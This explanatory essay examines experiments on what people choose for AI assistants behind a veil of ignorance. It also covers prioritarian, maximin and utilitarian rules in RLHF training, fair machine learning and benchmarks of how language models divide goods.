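Earlier researchers mostly attributed concern for the worst off behind a veil to caution about ending up at the bottom. Weidinger and colleagues think fairness matters more. Two readers checked each participant's written explanation for mentions of fairness, equality or equitability, without knowing the participant's group, and a third settled their disagreements. In study 1, these mentions explained 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained 6.5% and a liberal-conservative scale explained 2.5%. In study 4, mentions of fairness explained 29.8% and attitudes to risk 8.9%. These percentages are Nagelkerke's R² values, which measure how much each factor improves a model's fit to the choices.

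The comparison between fairness and caution as motives is tilted toward fairness, because participants explained themselves after they had chosen and had seen who received the trees. Someone who has just told an assistant to help disadvantaged players will naturally call that fair, whatever her motive was, so her explanation partly restates her choice. The questions about risk did not ask participants to explain their choice. One participant wrote that, not knowing which field they would get, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". This could reflect a commitment to fairness or a wish to play safe.

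The researchers randomly assigned participants to choose behind the veil or not, so we can be fairly confident that the veil caused the change in choices in studies 1 to 4. We can be less confident that thinking about fairness caused it, because that was not randomly assigned. In study 5, participants behind the veil mentioned fairness significantly more often than the control group but did not choose the study's prioritarian principle significantly more often. In study 4, they chose it significantly more often (P = .049) but did not mention fairness significantly more often (P = .06), though both results were close to the significance threshold.

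Study 4 gives another reason to doubt that fairness explains the results. Its participants knew that the other players were bots, which gain nothing from a larger harvest, yet the veil still made them more likely to help the poorest fields. They may have been protecting their own bonus, like the students in Schildberg-Hörisch's experiment, who gave up nearly as much when their choice affected nobody else. Or they may have been used to sharing with people and carried the habit over to bots. Participants behind the veil did mention fairness more often in study 2, where they believed the other players were human, than in study 4.

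### Which rule did participants choose?

Weidinger and colleagues describe their prioritarian principle in ways that do not amount to the same rule. They label it as an instruction to help the most disadvantaged players, but their methods section defines it as maximising the minimum outcome for the group, which is maximin. In study 3, the assistant worked mainly in the two poorer fields, so it also helped the second-poorest player, which maximin does not require while the poorest player is still behind.

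None of these descriptions includes a weight for the poorer players, so the assistant, unlike a follower of Parfit's view, never has a reason to stop helping the poorer fields, however many trees the group loses as a result. The label also depends on how people compare with the rest of the group. If every field had a hundred more trees, the assistant would still help the same players, although on Parfit's view giving them an extra tree would then matter less.

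An example with invented figures shows how little we can learn from a single choice of this kind. Suppose the fields yield 10, 20, 40 and 80 trees, and the assistant can add either 10 trees to each of the two poorer fields or 30 to each of the two richer ones. Suppose too that each tree benefits whoever receives it by the same amount.

| Rule | Which fields it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Richer | 60 extra trees are better than 20 |
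| Priority view, γ below about 0.83 | Richer | The weight on the poorer players is too small |
| Priority view, γ above about 0.83 | Poorer | The smaller gain counts for more |
| Maximin | Poorer | The lowest harvest rises from 10 to 20 |
| Telic egalitarianism, if equality counts for enough | Poorer | The harvests end up closer together |

Someone who helps the poorer fields could therefore have a γ of 1, a γ of 10, or no γ at all. Even a utilitarian might make the same choice if the trees represent money rather than well-being. At most, the choice sets a lower limit on γ, and only if we already know the person is a prioritarian.

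An experimenter could separate these people by offering a series of choices in which the help for the poorer fields shrinks. If each richer field could still gain 30 trees, someone with a γ of 1 would switch to the richer fields once the assistant could add fewer than 7.5 trees to each poorer field. Someone with a γ of 2 would switch at about 1.3 trees, and a follower of maximin would never switch. To identify the telic egalitarians, the experimenter could ask whether it would be in any way better if trees in the densest field died and nobody gained.

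The readers who sorted the written explanations put fairness and equality into the same category, so their counts cannot be used to tell telic egalitarians from prioritarians.

In the experiments, people who did not know their field more often told the assistant to help the players with the least. This does not show that they endorsed maximin or prioritarianism in Parfit's sense, because nobody asked them how much they would give up for a small gain to the poorest player.

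### Other limits, and what has followed

All the participants lived in the United Kingdom, and none could lose more than a small bonus. Weidinger and Gabriel called the work a proof of concept in a Nautilus interview, *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023). In a statement to Dolan, Weidinger, McKee and Gabriel said they had asked about AI only in a harvesting scenario and would like to see whether the results hold in other applications, regions and cultures. Gabriel's own paper gives a reason to expect differences between applications, because he thinks people behind the veil would choose different principles for a personal assistant, a company's product and a system that helps run public services.

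As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the five studies or a critique devoted to them, but other researchers have run related experiments. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, 2023) used the veil to study moral judgments about autonomous vehicles. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's income experiment with groups of AI agents instead of people. Like the human groups, the agents favoured maximising income above a guaranteed floor, and they agreed on it more often than the humans had. Their judgments varied with the underlying language model and the language of their persona descriptions.

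This does not show what people would choose for an AI assistant, but the popularity of the floor among Frohlich and Oppenheimer's human groups suggests a gap in the 2023 design. Some participants who chose to help the disadvantaged might have preferred to guarantee every player a minimum harvest and then collect as many trees as possible. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such combinations, along with principles such as giving everyone equal benefits.

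They also write that empirical evidence "cannot conclusively settle the question" of how to choose values for AI, because the question is normative. In the interview with Nautilus, Weidinger and Gabriel say that such choices need democratically legitimate procedures, but they call priority for the worst off "a good starting point". The experiments support that recommendation only if a principle is fair because people would choose it without knowing their own position. Parfit rejects that assumption, as his example of the great burden shows.

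## Distributive rules in AI training and in model behaviour, 2022 to 2026

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel uses Rawls's theory of justice, rather than experimental evidence, to argue that AI systems should pay attention to the worst off. Rawls held that principles of justice apply to the basic structure of society. Gabriel argues that this structure now consists partly of technical systems, and that AI increasingly shapes how they work. If a state uses AI in its courts or welfare services, Rawls's principles therefore apply to the AI as well. Such systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, which requires particular attention to their effects on the worst off.

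This keeps Rawls's focus on major institutions and rights, which the instruction in the 2023 experiments omits. But "particular attention" is too vague to serve as a rule, and people who build AI systems have had to be more exact.

### Training a model for the group it serves worst

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard method for training language models. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

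A single reward model averages over people who disagree. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that this leaves some groups badly served, and that the problem grows as a group gets smaller and its preferences more unusual. Their alternative uses several reward models. An algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. The language model's training then has the objective

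maximise over π: min over u of F_u(π) − β · D(π, π_ref),

where π is the language model in training, F_u(π) is the average reward its answers earn from group u's reward model, D measures how far it has moved from the original model π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to please that group more. This is maximin applied to groups.

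The first test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and two simulated groups. The majority, 80% of the data, preferred film reviews with positive sentiment, and the minority preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the new method produced reviews that were positive and short. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the human judges, and measured how often each group would prefer its answers to those of the untrained version. They compared their method with ordinary training on three sets of preferences, each with four ratios between the two groups. Both groups did better with the new method in nine of the twelve comparisons. In the other three, the larger group lost about one percentage point or less and the smaller group gained between 4 and 16 points.

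These results favour the method but give little support to maximin. Even if we weight each group by its size, the gains exceed the losses in all twelve comparisons, so a utilitarian who took these percentages as a measure of benefit would choose the same model.

Reading the method as priority for the worse off has two further problems. First, the group a model serves worst need not be badly off in any other way. It could be wealthy people with unusual tastes in prose. Second, people's comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward in one group's model would not change how well it predicts that group's choices, but it could change which group has the lowest average. Identifying the worst-off group therefore requires some way to set the reward levels, just as the priority formula requires a choice of zero.

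Later work has kept maximin and also considered other rules. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh et al., 2024) applied maximin to a training method without a separate reward model. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong et al., 2024) analysed training under three rules: maximising the sum of the parties' utilities, maximising their product, and leximin.

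### A weight for the worst-off group

Research on fair machine learning, which mostly concerns automated decisions about loans, jobs or medical treatment, contains a rule closer to Parfit's view. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, define prioritarianism for two social groups as choosing the decision rule that maximises

k · (average utility of the worse-off group) + (average utility of the better-off group), with k > 1.

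They note that maximin is the extreme case in which the weight is infinite. If we treat the two children in Nagel's family as the two groups, the weighted rule favours the city once the weight, k, is greater than 5. If the suburb would raise the healthy child's welfare to 500, k would have to be greater than 480. Anyone who uses the weighted rule therefore has to choose a number for how much the better-off group may lose for the sake of the other, and other people can dispute that number.

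The rule still differs from Parfit's. The weight depends only on which group is behind, so it doesn't fall if both groups become much better off. It resembles Buchak's weights in this respect, and with k = 3 the rule ranks the family's options exactly as her r(p) = p² does. The rule also uses group averages, so a very poor member of the better-off group gets no extra weight.

Baumann and colleagues illustrate their framework with a cancer drug that cures some patients without harm and gives others severe side effects. They value a cure without side effects at 0, a year of untreated cancer at −0.4 and a year of side effects at −0.8, so treatment is worthwhile only for patients with a more than 50% chance of avoiding side effects. Fewer patients in the minority group have such a chance, so the hospital treats fewer of them. Statistical parity, a common fairness measure, requires equal treatment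 rates for both groups. The levelling down objection applies here, because the hospital could meet this requirement only by treating minority patients whom the drug would probably harm, or by withholding it from majority patients whom it would probably help. Treating a minority patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects, for example, would lower that patient's expected value from −0.4 to −0.56.

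Baumann and colleagues adopt maximin for this case because they think caution suits decisions about health. But treating exactly the patients who can expect to benefit is best for both groups, so utilitarians and prioritarians would recommend it too. The case therefore counts against statistical parity but does not favour any one of the alternatives. Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), includes the framework and identifies further cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

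Some computer scientists treat prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, as the same principle as maximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst off. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) sorted the ethical principles they found in 60 papers into a taxonomy for developers. They list "Prioritarianism/Maximin" as one principle, elsewhere called just "Maximin", and define it as maximising the minimum utility. A developer who used this definition to implement prioritarianism would build a system that follows maximin.

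### Agreement instead of a distributive rule

Some researchers would rather not choose a distributive rule in advance. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Levine, Franklin and colleagues, including Gabriel, propose that an AI system should do what the people affected would agree to if they could bargain fairly and with full information. Working this out takes a lot of computation, so the system should use shortcuts when they are good enough. It can follow an established rule in a familiar case and simulate the negotiation in an unusual or important one, such as deciding whether to open a protected file when its owner is unreachable and would probably consent.

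The proposal does not specify a pattern of distribution, but anyone who implements it needs some account of what people would agree to. Levine and colleagues suggest one from the economist John Nash, which is to choose the arrangement with the largest product of everyone's gains relative to no agreement. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of its factors' logarithms, so this looks like the priority formula with γ = 1, except that it applies to gains rather than to how well off people are.

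Suppose Ann is at 10 and Ben at 80. One arrangement gives each of them 4 more units, and another gives Ann 2 and Ben 9. Nash's solution maximises the product of the gains, so it is the second arrangement (2 × 9 = 18, against 4 × 4 = 16). It would be the same if Ann had started at 80 and Ben at 10. A prioritarian with γ = 1 multiplies the final levels instead, and so chooses the first arrangement (14 × 84 = 1,176, against 12 × 89 = 1,068). Nash's solution protects people who would gain little from the agreement, but gives them no priority for having been badly off before it.

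Levine and colleagues also describe a less demanding method, in which a system adds up everyone's welfare using weights that people have agreed on beforehand. They call equal weights a reasonable default, which makes the default utilitarian. The proposal also allows people to agree to give the worse off more weight, and they acknowledge other standards, including Scanlon's test of whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. A person facing Parfit's great burden would have a strong case under that test.

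Developers' statements of their models' values leave the matter even more open. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) lists fairness and the protection of vulnerable groups among many considerations, without ranking them. It also mentions veils of ignorance and the golden rule as ideals that can help the model act in ways different people could accept. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec explain fairness mainly as consistency, meaning that a model does not treat people differently because of their demographic traits. Neither document specifies how much a benefit to a worse-off person should count, so a model that follows them must weigh such benefits case by case, based on its training.

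### How models divide goods

Researchers have asked models to divide things among people to find out which distributive rules the models follow. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) ten problems that economists had previously put to people. Each problem lists what several items are worth to each person and asks for the fairest division. Each model answered every problem 100 times.

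Hosseini and Khanna scored the answers against several standards. A division is equitable if the gap between the best-off and worst-off person is as small as possible, and envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's share. They also checked for maximin and for the greatest total. They use an example with three items and two people to show how the standards conflict. We can add the priority view to this example if we treat the values as well-being.

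| Values received | Total | Lowest | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 and 35, with one item thrown away | 70 | 35 | Someone who cares only about equality |
| 45 and 65 | 110 | 45 | A follower of maximin, or a prioritarian with γ above about 2.07 |
| 80 and 40 | 120 | 40 | A utilitarian, or a prioritarian with γ below about 2.07 |

A prioritarian with γ = 1 therefore chooses 80 and 40. Hosseini and Khanna's scoring counts that choice as failing maximin and so groups this prioritarian with utilitarians, while one with γ = 3 passes and is grouped with followers of Rawls. The share of answers that satisfy maximin therefore doesn't measure how much priority a model gives to the worse off.

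With that caution, the main result is that the models seldom minimised inequality. In one problem, 32.6% of the human respondents chose the only perfectly equal division. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. The models more often produced envy-free divisions or divisions with a high total. Where no division satisfied both maximin and envy-freeness, the models tended to choose the envy-free one.

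It is unclear how much these answers reflect the models' values. The models often gave each item in turn to whoever valued it most, and their explanations contained wrong comparisons and misused definitions. When Hosseini and Khanna instead let the models choose from a list of complete divisions, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one in more than 60% of its answers to each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also usually chose equality. Gemini and Llama almost never did. GPT-4o and Claude apparently favoured equality when they did not have to work out how to achieve it.

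One of the five menus came from the example in the table. In that menu, the equal division leaves both people worse off than either of the other two divisions would, so GPT-4o was usually choosing to level down. Prioritarians, utilitarians and followers of maximin would all reject that choice.

### Output, equality and tasks

By contrast, models appeared to favour output over equality in the benchmark from *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Twenty models assigned mathematics and general-knowledge questions, one at a time, to twelve smaller language models. The same recipients have an advantage throughout the question sequences, so an allocator gets more correct answers by relying on a few of them.

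The benchmark counts each question a recipient gets as a work opportunity, and therefore as welfare. It measures efficiency as correct answers relative to cost, and fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of questions each recipient gets. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all recipients get the same number of questions and close to 1 when one recipient gets nearly all of them. The overall score is fairness multiplied by efficiency.

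| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the highest-scoring model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Always a recipient with one of the best records so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| Always the recipient with the fewest questions so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |

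Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation. I doubt this, because no model reached an efficiency of 70, while simply relying on the recipients with the best records gave 122. A committed utilitarian would have done far better on output. Fifteen of the 20 models also had a lower overall score than random choice, so many of them may simply have been poor at the task. Their allocations also shifted easily, becoming less equal when the length of their answers was limited and more equal when prompts contained threats or temptations.

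The fairness score would not show priority for the worse off even if the recipients were people. An allocator can raise it by withholding questions from the busiest recipients without giving anyone else more, which is again levelling down. A similar rule, which multiplies average well-being by one minus the Gini coefficient of well-being, is defensible because both factors concern the same good. It gives the same results as Buchak's r(p) = p², and for Nagel's city it gives 15 × 5/6 = 12.5. Here, however, equality is measured in the recipients' questions and efficiency in the answers, which benefit someone else, if anyone.

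### Newer models

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, up to GPT-5.6-Terra, as recipients of a share. In a typical question, four pirates divide ten pieces of treasure, and the model must say whether it accepts its own share or would swap with another pirate. The researchers matched each model's 1,500 answers to those of 150 people who had seen the same questions. The main models agreed with the matching human answer between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, at 61%, agreed less often than Phi-4, a much smaller model.

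The models were stricter than people about what counts as a fair share, and they almost never accepted a swap that would help another pirate at their own expense, though some people did. A prioritarian might well accept such a swap if the other pirate were much worse off. But the questions describe only what the treasure is worth to each pirate, not how their lives are going, and Han and colleagues deliberately leave out standards based on need. They found broadly the same pattern in scenarios with refugees and disaster relief, where need would be an obvious consideration, but they didn't test what a model would do if one refugee had less than the rest.

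Deck and colleagues tested more directly which principle a model would choose, by replicating the veil experiment on income. In the main comparison, 29 of 33 groups of AI agents and 23 of 34 human groups chose the average with a floor. No AI group and only one human group chose maximin. With a set of Chinese language models, however, 14 of 33 groups chose maximin, compared with 4 of 33 for a set of American ones. When the agents' persona descriptions were in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree on any principle. Because the results varied this much with the model and the language, they do not show a general preference among AI agents. The agents' incomes were also only symbolic, so their choices cannot reflect the fear of poverty that may influence people behind a veil. The experiment used the same options as the original, which did not include the priority view.

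*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more controlled test, using 23 profiles that give different weights to equality and other goals. Some profiles are averse to inequality and others favour it. The researchers turn each profile into written instructions for a model and check whether its choices match the intended weights. This could show whether a model can follow a distributive instruction at all, though aversion to inequality is an egalitarian aim rather than a prioritarian one.

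*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) proposes comparing a model's judgments when it has no assigned identity, when it has a particular social position, and when it reasons behind a veil of ignorance. A further condition would tell the model that it is equally likely to occupy any position, which would separate Harsanyi's reasoning from Rawls's. Neuman also proposes inventing societies with unfamiliar groups, and reversing familiar ones so that a historically dominant group is the poorest. If a model still favoured the usually disadvantaged group after the reversal, it would be responding to the group's name rather than to how badly off its members are.
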